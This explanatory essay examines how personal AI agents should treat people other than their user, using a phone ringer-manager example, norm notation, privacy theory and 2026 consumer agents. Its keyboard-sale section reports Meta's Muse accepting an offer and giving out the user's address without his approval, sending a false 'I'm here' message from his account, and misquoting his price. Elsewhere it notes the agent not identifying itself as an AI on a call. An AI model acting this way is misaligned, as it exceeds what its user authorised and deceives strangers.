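# Socially intelligent personal agents: serving one user while respecting the other people affected

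## The assistant, its user and the other people it affects

A personal agent, or assistant, is software that acts and communicates on behalf of one person. It may silence a phone, answer an email, move an appointment or call a restaurant to book a table. Many of these actions also affect other people, such as the friend whose call goes unanswered, the colleagues who hear the ringtone or an acquaintance named in the email. These people did not install the software and usually cannot change its settings. Researchers working on socially intelligent personal agents ask what an agent owes them, and how a developer can build one that takes them into account while still serving its user.

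Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2017), in *Arnor*, introduced the term "socially intelligent personal agent", or SIPA, for an agent that attends to the experience of everyone its actions affect, including people who never use it. They explain Arnor, their method for designing such agents, through one example, a program that sets a phone's ringer.

### A call during a meeting

Alice's phone has a ringer manager, a program that sets the phone to ring loudly, vibrate or stay silent for each incoming call. Alice is in an important meeting with two coworkers, Charlie and Dave, when her friend Bob calls.

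Suppose that Bob only wants to chat. In *Engineering Socially Intelligent Personal Agents via Norms*, a short paper on his doctoral work, Ajmeri (2017) has the program use the fact that Bob's calls are generally casual. It keeps the phone silent, sends Bob a message that Alice is in a meeting, and reminds Alice to call him back when the meeting ends. Charlie and Dave notice nothing, and Bob has to wait but knows why. As a side effect, the message reveals to Bob something about where Alice is and what she is doing.

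Now suppose the situation is the same except that Bob has had a car accident and is calling for help. Bob's phone also runs a ringer manager, which signals to Alice's that the call is urgent. In Ajmeri and colleagues' version, Alice's phone then rings loudly, and her ringer manager notifies Charlie and Dave of the situation. They presume that coworkers who know the reason would not frown at her.

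In the doctoral paper, the phone could instead vibrate in the emergency, so that Alice learns of the urgency and the others can carry on with their meeting. Both papers appeared in the same year and share an author, so even the people who devised the example had no single obvious setting for the urgent call. Vibration disturbs Charlie and Dave less, but Alice is more likely to miss it, for instance if her phone is in a bag, and then Bob gets no help. Either mistake, disturbing the meeting or missing the call, may harm someone other than the phone's owner.

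### User, secondary stakeholder and bystander

Alice is the user, or primary stakeholder, because she interacts with the ringer manager directly and it acts on her behalf. The other people its actions affect, Bob, Charlie and Dave, are secondary stakeholders.

Bob began the exchange and wants to reach Alice, or at least to hear that he cannot. The two coworkers, Charlie and Dave, take no part in it and only want to work undisturbed by Alice's phone. A secondary stakeholder who takes no part in the exchange is a bystander. The term covers people within earshot of the phone, whom Ajmeri and colleagues call "neighbors", as well as someone far away whom an agent mentions in a message to a third person.

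A person can be a stakeholder without having any goal that involves the agent. Arnor requires developers to list such people too, because the user's plans still affect them. Besides people in the meeting room, the paper's list for the ringer includes Alice's mother, Erin, who also phones her, and the strangers who sit near Alice in a theater.

The labels describe a person's part in one event, so the same person can have a different label in another. Charlie is a bystander when Bob calls, but if Charlie phones Alice from the airport tomorrow, he will be the caller and will want the same thing from her phone that Bob did.

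| Person | Bob phones Alice during the meeting | Charlie phones Alice the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | User | User |
| Bob | Secondary stakeholder, as the caller | Not affected |
| Charlie | Secondary stakeholder, as a bystander | Secondary stakeholder, as the caller |
| Dave | Secondary stakeholder, as a bystander | Bystander again, if he is sitting near Alice |

A developer therefore cannot permanently sort Alice's contacts into people who want to reach her and people who want quiet. Charlie has an interest in both, because a phone that never rings in meetings spares him an interruption today but could block his own call tomorrow. Bob is a secondary stakeholder of Alice's ringer manager while also being the user of his own. Each program serves one user, and the two have to exchange information for the emergency call to get through.

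### Context, norms and sanctions

Context means the circumstances that determine which expectations apply. For the ringer, these are mainly the place, the people nearby, the caller's relationship to Alice and the urgency of the call. Bob's call after the accident differed from his casual call only in urgency, but that changed what the phone should do. Some places allow more than one setting. In a library, for example, silent and vibrate both avoid disturbing other readers, so the program can choose between them based on the rest of the situation.

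Context can also change during a meeting. Ajmeri and colleagues' simulated tests of ringer programs included a meeting in which all but two of the participants leave, one in which the commitment to keep phones silent expires partway through, and one in which the others begin to react more mildly to a loud ring. In each case, a "silent" setting chosen when Alice walked in would be out of date.

A social norm is an expectation that one party may legitimately hold of another in a given setting. For example, Alice owes callers an answer or, if she does not answer, a notice that she is unavailable. She also owes it to her coworkers to keep her phone from ringing aloud during meetings, either by silencing it or by setting it to vibrate. Ajmeri and colleagues write such norms in a formal notation that records who is accountable to whom, for what and under which condition. They class all three of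 these norms as commitments and distinguish them from prohibitions, such as a proctor's ban on answering phones in an examination hall.

Bob's call brings two of Alice's commitments into conflict, because her phone cannot both ring for him and keep the room quiet. Both commitments are legitimate, since Bob is entitled to expect a friend to be reachable, as are Charlie and Dave to expect a colleague not to disturb them.

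Norms are distinct from regular behavior, though the two are connected. Even if Dave's phone rings in every meeting, Charlie may still hold him to the norm of silencing it. But people come to prefer some norms over others with experience, and a norm that nobody follows or defends can lose its influence.

A sanction is a reaction to keeping or breaking a norm. It can be positive, negative or neutral, and ranges from a smile or a scowl to exclusion. If Alice answers Bob's call, he may thank her. If her phone rings loudly, Charlie may scowl, and if she takes calls in every meeting, her colleagues may stop inviting her. The agent can learn about a norm in one of two ways. Either someone states it directly, or the agent infers it from sanctions. But Charlie scowls at Alice, even though the agent chose the ringer mode, so the agent can learn from the scowl only if it receives some record of it.

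### What social intelligence adds to learning habits

Many assistants already adapt to their users. One that learns habits might detect that Alice silences her phone every Tuesday at ten and start doing it for her. On most days, that assistant would behave exactly as a SIPA would, so Alice couldn't tell them apart.

An assistant that only learns habits differs from a SIPA when Alice's habits are a poor guide to what other people may expect of her. Say she has always left her ringer on loud, even in meetings. The habit-learning assistant will keep it loud, because nothing in its record counts against that. For a SIPA, Charlie's and Dave's expectations are reasons in themselves to choose a quieter setting. In the accident example, the habit-learning assistant fails in the opposite way. If Alice has silenced every call in every meeting so far, the reason to let the phone ring comes from Bob,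 not from her record.

Because Alice needs her coworkers' goodwill and cares what they think of her, an assistant with a good enough model of her wishes would spare Charlie and Dave for her sake, without any separate concern for them. This applies much less to the strangers in the theater, because she may never see them again and their annoyance matters little to her. An assistant that considers only her wishes therefore has little reason to keep quiet on evenings when she would rather not miss a call. A SIPA counts the strangers among its stakeholders whether or not Alice minds what they think.

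Ajmeri defines a SIPA as an agent that works for its user but also keeps to what secondary stakeholders expect, adjusts its behavior to the context, and aims at a social experience that is pleasant for all of them. "Social experience" means the combined experience of all the stakeholders, not just the user's. How to combine the experiences of four people into one is a further problem, which becomes pressing once somebody tries to quantify them.

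The definition also contains a tension. Ajmeri and colleagues write that each agent corresponds to one user and is loyal to that user, but in the discussion at the end of the paper they envision agents that act in the best interest of their stakeholders, not just the primary one. When the phone stays silent while Bob chats, the agent fits both descriptions. When what is best for Alice is bad for Dave, it cannot fully satisfy both. The main approaches differ largely in how much of each description they keep.

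### From the ringer to the consumer agents of 2026

In 2017 the ringer manager was a research exercise. Thirty students on a graduate computer science course built versions of it in a six-week study, and the researchers ran the finished programs in simulated meetings.

By December 2026 several large companies offered personal agents to the public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents an agent that sends email, fills in forms, negotiates for its user and checks what it remembers of friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) reported in November that Muse can also phone businesses for paying subscribers, and gave Meta's own count of more than 10 million users. Google launched its agent as Gemini Spark in May and renamed it Tasks in October. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for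 free, including calls to businesses*, reports that since 17 November it has been able to phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases. The calls are available in all but five US states, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*. On 2 December Google extended the free version of Tasks to 190 countries and territories, though La Nación's *Gemini Tasks, el agente de IA de Google, ya está disponible* (2026) lists the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria as exceptions. OpenAI's agents, called dots, reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide the same month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announces that a dot will soon have its own email address, so that a user can copy it into a scheduling thread. The company is also working on dots that take notes and raise issues during meetings, where they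 would interact with people other than their user, but it has given no date for this feature.

The safeguards in these products mostly concern the user. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help page that predates the name change, describes a similar confirmation before the agent sends communications. The recipient has no part in that approval. According to the same page, the agent can also move and cancel calendar events, which can change the plans of everyone invited.

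Businesses kept hanging up on Muse's calls during Meta's internal tests, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*. The article also reports that Resy, a restaurant booking platform, banned a New York venture capitalist after Instinct, a rival agent, checked the platform for tables on his behalf hundreds of times an hour. Both are sanctions in the sense above, and Resy imposed its sanction on the user. Calls also vary in how much they reveal about the caller. In a call to a car dealership that a Meta employee shared, Muse said it was calling on his behalf and transcribing the conversation but, as Engadget observed, did not explicitly identify itself as an AI.

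There are five main views on what an agent such as Alice's ringer manager owes Bob, Charlie and Dave. First, it can follow the norms of the setting, such as keeping quiet in a meeting, unless a stronger norm, such as one about emergencies, takes precedence. Second, it can estimate how good or bad each ringer mode would be for each of the four people, weight the estimates and choose the mode with the best total. Third, it can follow the maximin rule and choose the mode under which the worst-off person fares best. Fourth, it can act as Alice's representative, pursuing her interests within certain limits on what it may do to others. Fifth, it can let the people affected decide, so that Bob, Charlie and Dave have a say in how Alice's phone behaves around them.

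## What a wrong choice costs, and whom

A personal agent can act when it should have held back, for example by letting Alice's phone ring aloud in her meeting when Bob only wants to chat. It can also hold back when it should have acted, for example by keeping the phone silent when Bob calls after a car accident. These mistakes harm different people, and a setting that makes one less likely usually makes the other more likely.

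Ajmeri and colleagues describe four harms in their ringer example, three of them from a loud ring. The ring intrudes on Alice and her coworkers in the meeting, who all reasonably expect to be left alone. Charlie and Dave may give Alice nasty looks, and if she takes the call, they may overhear things about her and about Bob. The fourth harm comes from keeping the phone silent, since Bob may trust Alice less if she does not answer when he urgently needs her. The example leaves out the more direct harm, which is that Bob gets no help from her.

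| Mistake | Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| The phone rings when it should have stayed silent | Intrusion | Charlie, Dave and Alice |
| | Disapproval | Alice |
| | Information reaches people who overhear | Alice and Bob |
| The phone stays silent when it should have rung | Help does not come | Bob |
| | Loss of trust | Alice and Bob |

Either choice can harm Bob. If the phone stays silent, he may be stranded, and if Alice answers it in the meeting, two people he cannot see may hear his news.

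When the ringer manager cannot determine whether a call is urgent, either ringing or staying silent could be a mistake. Suppose a loud ring does harm *d* whatever the reason for the call, silence does harm *m* if the call is urgent and none if it is not, and the chance of an urgent call is *p*. The expected harm of silence is then *p* × *m*, so ringing does less harm when *p* is greater than *d*/*m*. If missing an emergency is a hundred times as bad as disturbing the meeting, the phone should ring whenever the chance of an emergency is above one in a hundred. Most calls that ring under this rule could still be casual, and Charlie and Dave would put up with many pointless interruptions for the sake of a rare important call. The calculation also weighs harm to them against harm to Bob as if one person bore both, which not everyone accepts as fair.

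The mistakes also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Charlie can scowl within seconds of a ring, but Alice may not hear about the accident until that evening, and her agent may never get that information. An agent that learns from people's reactions will usually get more evidence about when it was wrong to ring than about when it was wrong to stay silent.

### Which of these costs are privacy harms

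Ajmeri and colleagues treat the ring itself as a breach of privacy, even though nobody learns anything private from a ringtone. This makes more sense on a broad account of privacy like the one that the American law professor Daniel Solove gave in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006). Solove thought the word "privacy" too vague to guide judges and lawmakers, so he replaced it with sixteen specific problems in four groups:

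- Information collection covers surveillance and interrogation.
- Information processing covers what people do with information once they hold it, such as combining scattered facts about someone or using them for a new purpose.
- Information dissemination covers the spread of information, whether true or false.
- Invasion covers intrusion into someone's life and interference with their personal decisions.

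The loud ring is an intrusion, which Enterprivacy Consulting Group's chart *A Taxonomy of Privacy* defines as disturbing a person's tranquility or solitude. Intrusion doesn't require any exchange of information, so an agent can invade Charlie's privacy even if it discloses nothing.

The information Charlie overhears falls under dissemination. The chart defines disclosure as revealing true information that affects a person's security or how others judge them. If Bob had told Alice about the accident in confidence and her agent had passed it on, the agent would have breached confidentiality. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* explains that disclosure damages a person's reputation, whereas a breach of confidentiality betrays their trust. Solove uses "distortion" for a further problem, spreading false or misleading information about someone.

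Agents can cause some privacy harms without any event that would alert the people affected. Veronica Rivera, who teaches cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that an agent with access to its user's inbox also reads what friends and family have written, even if they never agreed to it. In Solove's terms this looks like exclusion, in which people do not know what information others hold about them and have no say in its use. Bob might object to this as much as Charlie objects to the ringtone, but only if he found out about it.

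The taxonomy does not cover Bob's unanswered emergency call, because not answering a friend reveals nothing about him and does not invade his solitude. A developer who counted only privacy harms would therefore conclude that the phone should never ring, which is a reason not to use privacy as the only measure of how an agent treats other people.

María Angel and Ryan Calo, two legal scholars, argued in 2024 that the taxonomy does not settle what counts as a privacy problem or what to do when the values inside it conflict. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, replies that narrow definitions do more damage because courts then overlook real harms, for example by treating anything exposed to the public in any way as no longer private. His reply is a good reason to keep the list broad, but it does not help a developer whose agent must choose between two problems on it, because the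 taxonomy does not rank them. If Alice's phone tells Charlie and Dave that it rang because Bob had an accident, they may mind the intrusion less, but the phone has disclosed something about Bob.

### How much a ringing phone disturbs people nearby

Experiments support the claim that a ringing phone harms the people who hear it. *The Distracting Effects of a Ringing Cell Phone* (Shelton, Elliott and colleagues, 2009) reports four, conducted in the laboratory and in a classroom. In the first, people did a task in silence or while hearing a standard ringtone, irrelevant tones, or an instrumental song they often came across (the Louisiana State University fight song, according to Education Week, 2009). Every kind of sound slowed people's responses, but they took longer to recover from the ringtone or the song than from the irrelevant tones.

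Someone posing as a student let a phone ring for 30 seconds during a lecture, and the real students did not know they were part of an experiment. When researchers tested them afterward, their scores were about 25% lower, according to HealthDay's *Stranger's Cell Phone Ring May Thwart Your Thinking* (2009). WashU's *Cell phone ringtones can pose major distraction, impair recall* (2009) reports that recall was even worse when the phone's owner rummaged around for it.

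Accounts differ on what the 25% is measured against. Education Week describes a comparison with students in uninterrupted classes. *Attentional disengagements in educational contexts*, a later study of distraction among students, describes a comparison between material taught during the ring and material taught before it. The second comparison is weaker evidence unless the two sets of material were equally hard.

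Another experiment avoids this problem because it had a control group. In *Costly Cell Phones*, 71 college students watched a video and took notes, supposedly for a study of note-taking. A phone rang twice during the video for one group and not at all for the other. Students who heard the phone did worse on questions about the material it interrupted and were less likely to have that material in their notes. The difference in the notes suggests that they missed the information at the time rather than forgetting it later. But only two test questions covered the interrupted material, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

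Neither experiment involved coworkers in a meeting. Charlie can ask Dave to repeat a sentence, which is impossible with a video, so he may miss less than the students did. Participants in Shelton's repeated trials also gradually learned to block out both ringtones and songs, and she suggested that people in an office where phones ring all day would get used to the noise. If so, the same ring would distract people more in a quiet room than in a noisy one. WashU adds that a ringtone may distract people more if it means something to them personally, such as the tone they use for a parent or a boss. Alice's ringtone may therefore disturb Charlie more than Dave if Charlie uses the same tone for his boss.

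Ringing phones are also only one of many distractions. In a diary study described in *Attentional disengagements in educational contexts*, external distractions, from coughing to an uncomfortable room temperature, accounted for 31% of the lapses students reported (22% while studying and 9% in class). Surveys with direct questions about phones give higher figures, but these can be hard to interpret. In *The potential effect of technology and distractions on undergraduate students' concentration*, 67% of students were distracted by phone use, a figure that does not separate their own phones from other people's.

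### Disapproval at the New York Philharmonic

Evidence on disapproval is less systematic. Shelton told HealthDay that she noticed classmates giving the owner of the ringing phone displeased looks, but her team did not measure this. A well-documented incident in a concert hall better shows what a phone's owner can go through.

On 10 January 2012, the New York Philharmonic was playing the quiet final section of Mahler's Ninth Symphony when an iPhone in the front row began playing its marimba ringtone. *NY Philharmonic Performance Halted by Ringing Cellphone* (Albrecht, 2012) reports that the conductor, Alan Gilbert, glared at the owner but kept going. After several more rings, he stopped the orchestra. People in the audience shouted angrily while the phone kept ringing and cheered when it stopped. The Philharmonic said Gilbert had never before interrupted a performance because of any disruption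 (Naharnet, 2012).

Two days later the phone's owner, whom the orchestra called Patron X, gave an interview to the New York Times, whose article NDTV carried. He was a business executive in his sixties who had subscribed to the orchestra for 20 years, and other people's ringing phones often annoyed him. His company had replaced his BlackBerry with an iPhone the day before the concert. According to the Times, he said he had made sure to turn the phone off, while CBS News reported that he had set it to silent. The CBS version fits the rest of the story better, because the noise came from the phone's alarm, which sounded even in silent mode.

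He had silenced his phone, but an alarm had been set by accident. He said he did not know that phones came with alarms, so he did not realize that the noise was coming from him. When Gilbert glared in his direction, he pressed some buttons to be sure, as others around him were doing, and the sound stopped. His wife found the alarm in the phone's settings on the way home.

Gruber (2012), who writes about Apple products, saw an interesting design problem behind the incident. An alarm that ignores silent mode is useful to someone who silences the phone at night and needs it to wake them. But the same rule let an unwanted alarm sound in the concert hall, and the phone had no way to distinguish a concert hall from a bedroom.

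The audience and the musicians suffered the intrusion, and there was no caller whose need could have justified it. Patron X suffered the disapproval, although he had tried to follow the norm and thought he had succeeded. People shouted in the hall and abused him online, and he said he had not slept for two days. An official identified him by his seat, called him the next day and politely asked him not to do it again. Patron X asked to speak to Gilbert, who accepted his apology and said he was sorry for what he had been through. The orchestra did not name Patron X publicly, which limited the damage to his reputation.

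This was an extreme case, as the Times article notes. The noise came during one of the most solemn moments in the music, lasted far longer than usual and came from a seat the conductor could not ignore. Alice would probably face nothing worse than a scowl. But people would blame her, as they blamed Patron X, for a sound her phone made under a rule she might not know about.

### The unanswered call

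Ajmeri and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that Bob's trust in Alice "may reduce" if she misses his urgent call. They also note that trust might grow if an agent shared the reasons for its decisions, but they leave this out of their model.

The legal scholars Citron and Solove (2022) describe a related harm. They include damage to relationships among the injuries that follow from privacy violations, alongside physical, economic, reputational and psychological harm. A review in Jotwell summarizes relationship harm as an immediate loss of confidentiality followed by damage to the trust the relationship needs to continue. This claim is also argued rather than measured, and it concerns people whose secrets have come out. Bob would instead lose trust because Alice was not there when he needed her.

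How much trust Bob loses in Alice probably depends on what he thinks happened, since he cannot see the meeting room. If he believes that Alice looked at her phone and ignored him, he has reason to doubt their friendship. If he knows that a program silenced the call before she could see it, he may blame the program, or Alice for letting it decide which of her friends can reach her. The harm of not getting help depends instead on how badly he is hurt and whether he can reach somebody else.

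### A keyboard sale that harmed both sides

In the meeting, what is good for Bob may be bad for Charlie and Dave. But one mistake can also harm both the user and a stranger. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. He told the story to the Associated Press, and the Los Angeles Times carried the article.

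Within a day, a stranger was standing outside Robb's house late at night. Muse had accepted the man's purchase offer, agreed to a pickup and given him Robb's home address. When he arrived, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was not there and knew nothing about the sale.

Muse had the address because Robb had entered it in his Marketplace profile as a pickup location. He had also granted Muse "always allow" permissions when he first connected it to that profile, but he thought it would still check with him before it accepted an offer or shared the address. Muse made another mistake over a different item, apparently suggesting to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that error without further comment.

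In Solove's terms, giving out the address was a disclosure, since it was true information that affected Robb's security. The chart based on the taxonomy gives a much graver example, in which a government agency reveals a person's address to a stalker, who murders the person. Robb had already been willing to give buyers his address, so an agent that treated anything its user had once shared as free to pass on would allow this disclosure. But he had not agreed to give it to this buyer at this hour. The message claiming that he was home, which Robb said was "almost like teasing the guy," is close to distortion, because it was false and made Robb look as if he was toying with the man.

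The visit could also have frightened him. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), a study of privacy incidents people had experienced, adds loss of psychological safety to Citron and Solove's list of harms. A stranger at the door late at night could easily cause that loss. Robb said the outcome could have been far worse if the stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

The buyer did nothing wrong either. He made an offer, Muse accepted it, and he went to the address he was given. Because of a false message, he stood outside a stranger's house at night with no keyboard. He had no way of knowing that software had written the message, and anyone inside could have taken him for a prowler. Little of this harmed his privacy, since Muse revealed nothing about him, but he lost time and had reason to feel deceived. His side of the story is known only through Robb, who says the two eventually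 made amends.

Muse made both kinds of mistake in this sale. It should have held back from closing the deal and sending out the address, and it should have told Robb that someone was coming. A short message asking whether he would be home that evening would have protected both him and the buyer. It would also have made the sale less convenient for Robb, who had tried Muse to see whether it could spare him the back-and-forth with buyers.

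## Following the norms of the setting

The earlier calculation weighed a loud ring against a missed emergency, which required numbers for how bad each would be and how likely the emergency was. An agent that follows norms can act without most of these numbers. Its developer asks what Charlie, Dave and Bob may legitimately expect of Alice during a meeting, and the agent acts accordingly.

Following a norm is appealing partly because the agent does not have to weigh Charlie's annoyance against Bob's need. The two have no common unit, and a phone has little evidence about either. If the norm is that phones stay quiet in meetings except in emergencies, the agent only has to determine whether Alice is in a meeting and whether the call is an emergency, though both may be hard to find out.

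Norms also make the agent predictable. Charlie knows what will happen when a phone receives a call in a meeting, and Bob can take silence to mean that Alice is busy. An agent that judged each call separately might ring on Monday and stay silent on Tuesday, for reasons nobody in the room could see. *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* (Van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser, 2015) reports a lesson from Tambe and colleagues, who had deployed personal assistants in offices. Users could find it disconcerting when an assistant did not act the same way every day, even when it had learned to behave better. Coworkers have even more reason to want consistency, because they cannot see the assistant's settings.

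A norm also gives bystanders a specific basis for complaint. If Alice's phone rings aloud for a casual call, Charlie can say which norm it broke. If the phone had instead relied on an estimate of how annoyed he would be, he would have to dispute an estimate he has never seen.

### Why norms should not be fixed rules

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues accept that software for everyday life has to follow norms, but object to how developers usually build them in. Their main example is geofencing, in which software tracks a person's location and sends an alert when that person leaves a set area. A parent who uses it for a child in effect sets two norms: the child should not leave the area, and the software must notify that parent at once if the child does. The product contains both as fixed rules.

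Suppose the other parent comes home early and takes the child along to buy groceries. The alert frightens the first parent for no reason. Or suppose someone is preparing a birthday surprise for the first parent and doesn't want the software to reveal where the child is. That expectation is reasonable, but the product can't account for it because it contains only one person's norms.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the rules for cases like these in advance, because the right ones depend on people's abilities (which change, for example with dementia), who belongs to the group, and what counts as unsafe in a particular neighborhood. They want the software to store norms as explicit statements that it can reason about while it runs. People in the user's life who have the appropriate rights could then add or change the norms.

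Before accepting a new norm, the agent should check whether it conflicts with existing ones. Suppose Charlie asks that Alice's phone never make a sound near him, but the agent has already committed to letting it ring for emergencies. The agent should tell him immediately that it cannot promise this, so that he doesn't find out in the middle of a meeting. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose a research program and did not build or test such an agent, so they argue for explicit norms but offer no evidence that agents with them treat people better.

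### Writing a norm down

The notation that Ajmeri and colleagues use for norms comes from earlier work by one of them, Munindar Singh:

N(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)

The subject is the party the norm binds, and the object is the party the subject is accountable to. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force. The consequent is what the subject must bring about or, in a prohibition, must not bring about. A sanction has the same form, but its consequent is the reaction the subject faces.

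| Type | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | C(phone user, coworker, place = meeting, ring = silent) | In a meeting, phone users owe it to their coworkers to keep their phones silent |
| Prohibition | P(phone user, proctor, place = examination, answer call) | In an examination, the proctor forbids phone users to answer calls |
| Sanction | S(phone user, coworker, place = meeting and ring = loud, feedback = scowl) | A phone user whose phone rings loudly in a meeting gets a scowl from coworkers |

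The prohibition given here differs from the printed version, which has "ring = silent" as its consequent. By the paper's definition, the printed version would forbid silence, but according to the accompanying text, the proctor forbids answering calls. A program that followed the printed formula would do the opposite of what its developer meant.

Each norm is directed from one party to another, which determines who can complain if it is broken. Alice owes it to Charlie and Dave to keep her phone silent, so they can hold her to it, but Bob has no standing to complain that her phone disturbed a meeting he did not attend. The antecedent also limits how long the norm applies, so Alice's commitment ends when the meeting does.

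### Norms for what the agent tells people

If the phone stays silent, Alice's ringer manager sends Bob a message, such as "Alice is in a meeting with Charlie." Whether to mention Charlie depends on norms about information, not noise. The best-developed account of these norms is contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, an information science professor at Cornell Tech. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that protecting privacy means keeping to the norms of the context in which people gather or pass on information. A "context" here is a social domain such as healthcare, education or family life, with its own roles, activities and purposes. This is narrower than the sense used for the ringer, where context includes the place and the urgency of a call.

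In a later statement of the theory, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it conforms to legitimate norms of its context. To check this, one must specify five parameters.

| Parameter | In the message to Bob |
|---|---|
| Subject, the person the information is about | Alice and Charlie |
| Sender | Alice's ringer manager, on her behalf |
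| Recipient | Bob, as Alice's friend |
| Information type | What Alice is doing, and with whom |
| Transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes | The program sends it automatically because Bob called and Alice did not answer |

("Subject" has a different meaning here than in the norm notation, where it is the party whom the norm binds.)

"Alice is in a meeting" probably conforms to the norms of friendship, since friends commonly tell each other why they cannot talk. Adding "with Charlie" introduces a second subject, who knows Alice from work and may never have met Bob. If this is the weekly staff meeting, probably nobody will mind. But if Charlie is confiding in Alice about a complaint against his manager, and Bob plays tennis with that manager, the same words could seriously harm Charlie. Changing a single parameter can make an acceptable message unacceptable,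 which is why Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five.

*Xipho* (Murukannaiah and Singh, 2014) had already described a ringer manager with three kinds of message for callers. The generic message asks the caller to leave a name and number, the abstract one says that the phone's owner is in a meeting, and the detailed one adds the companion's name and the café where they are meeting. The paper treats the choice as a matter of the owner's privacy. Under contextual integrity, Charlie's privacy is also a reason to choose the abstract message, which tells Bob what he needs to know without mentioning Charlie.

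The theory differs from the view that privacy means secrecy. On that view, every message to Bob reduces Alice's privacy, which she gives up in exchange for his goodwill. For Nissenbaum, an appropriate message doesn't reduce her privacy at all. Nissenbaum also rejects the idea that notice and consent are enough. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) objects that people cannot understand all the facts relevant to a real choice when a website asks them to agree. Personal agents raise an additional problem, because Alice may agree to the ringer manager's terms but Charlie never sees them.

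Contextual integrity does not apply to the ring itself, which passes on no information. An agent therefore needs norms about noise as well as information, and the four-part notation can express both.

### From goals to a ringer setting

Arnor, a design method by Ajmeri and colleagues, has four steps. The developer first lists the people involved and their goals. Alice wants to be reachable, to let callers know when she is not, to work uninterrupted and to avoid annoying people nearby. The developer then matches these goals with the available plans, which here are the three ringer modes. A loud ring helps Alice to be reachable and Bob to reach her, and silence helps everyone who wants to work.

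Next, the developer identifies the contexts in which each goal matters and where goals conflict. In a meeting or a theater, Alice's wish to be reachable conflicts with her wish to work undisturbed and not annoy others. The developer then writes down social expectations as norms, looks for conflicts between them and records which norm takes precedence in each context.

In the notation, the three commitments that bear on Bob's call are:

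- An answer for callers: C(phone user, caller, call, ring = loud).
- Quiet for coworkers during meetings: C(phone user, coworkers, call, ring = silent or ring = vibrate).
- A notice for callers who get no answer: C(phone user, caller, call, ring = silent and notify).

When Bob calls during the meeting, Alice's commitment to answer requires a loud ring, but her commitment to her coworkers rules it out. The developer resolves the conflict by recording that quiet takes precedence over answering in meetings, which leaves the silent and vibrate settings. Because Alice won't answer, she must also notify Bob. Only silent with a message to Bob satisfies both remaining commitments, and this is the right result for a casual call.

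The same order of precedence would keep the phone silent after Bob's accident, so the developer has to reverse it for urgent calls. Even then, the developer can easily miss a case. Ajmeri and colleagues list a commitment to answer urgent calls from family and mention answering urgent calls from coworkers, but Bob is a friend, so an agent given only those two norms would ignore his call.

Whether Alice's phone rings aloud in the meeting also depends on how the commitment to answer defines being reachable. As written, only a loud ring satisfies that commitment. If it read "loud or vibrate," vibration would satisfy both it and the commitment to coworkers, and the two would not conflict.

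The last step, social experience, deals most directly with how bystanders fare, but it is the least developed. The developer considers how people's actions affect the norms over time and has the agent favor actions that improve everyone's experience. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that an agent could choose an action by constructing arguments, for instance from its consequences or from popular opinion, but they do not work out how a ringer would do this.

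### What the comparison with Xipho found

Ajmeri and colleagues tested Arnor against Xipho, a method by Murukannaiah and Singh for designing agents that adapt to their user's context. In an earlier study with 46 students, modeling an application took less time and effort with Xipho than with Tropos, the general method it extends.

A developer using Xipho works mainly from the phone owner's point of view and treats callers and people nearby as sources of information. This can still lead to considerate behavior. In Murukannaiah and Singh's worked example, an urgent call makes the phone vibrate in quiet surroundings and ring in noisy ones, so Alice's phone would vibrate for Bob's emergency call. But they also suggest that a phone could be silent near a colleague, vibrate near a family member and ring loudly near a stranger. That might suit an owner who has to keep seeing colleagues and family,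 but it would be bad for the strangers in the theater, whom Arnor requires the developer to list as stakeholders.

The researchers divided the thirty graduate students who built ringer managers into two groups with similar skills. One group used Arnor and the other used Xipho. After each work session, students recorded their hours and rated the difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The researchers calculated effort by multiplying hours by difficulty.

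| Measure | Arnor | Xipho |
|---|---|---|
| Average development time | 13.27 hours | 17.72 hours |
| Average effort | 61.54 | 96.6 |
| Quality of the design models | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Adaptability coverage (share of the required adaptations that worked) | 80% | 80% |
| Adaptability correctness (share of the attempted adaptations that worked) | 100% | 95% |
| Norm compliance in simulated meetings | Mostly similar | Mostly similar |

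Students who used Arnor finished in about a quarter less time and found the work easier. The paper gives no significance tests for time or effort, and because the effort measure includes hours, the two figures are not independent.

The study is better evidence that Arnor makes such agents easier to develop than that it makes them treat bystanders better. Arnor's programs complied with norms slightly more often than Xipho's when the norms stayed fixed, and otherwise did about as well. They drew fewer sanctions in three of the four simulated scenarios. In the fourth, where coworkers became more tolerant of ringing, they took slightly longer to adapt and drew slightly more sanctions. Because the coworkers were also simulated, the study did not measure effects on real bystanders. Ajmeri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Arnor yields agents of "higher quality," although the quality of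 the design models did not differ significantly.

Compliance may have been similar because both groups had the same assignment, to build a ringer manager that adapts to the expectations and sanctions of callers and people nearby. The Xipho group therefore already knew that bystanders mattered. A comparison with developers who weren't told this would better test whether thinking in norms changes how an agent treats people. Even perfect compliance would not show that the agent's norms are fair.

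### Who decides which norm gives way

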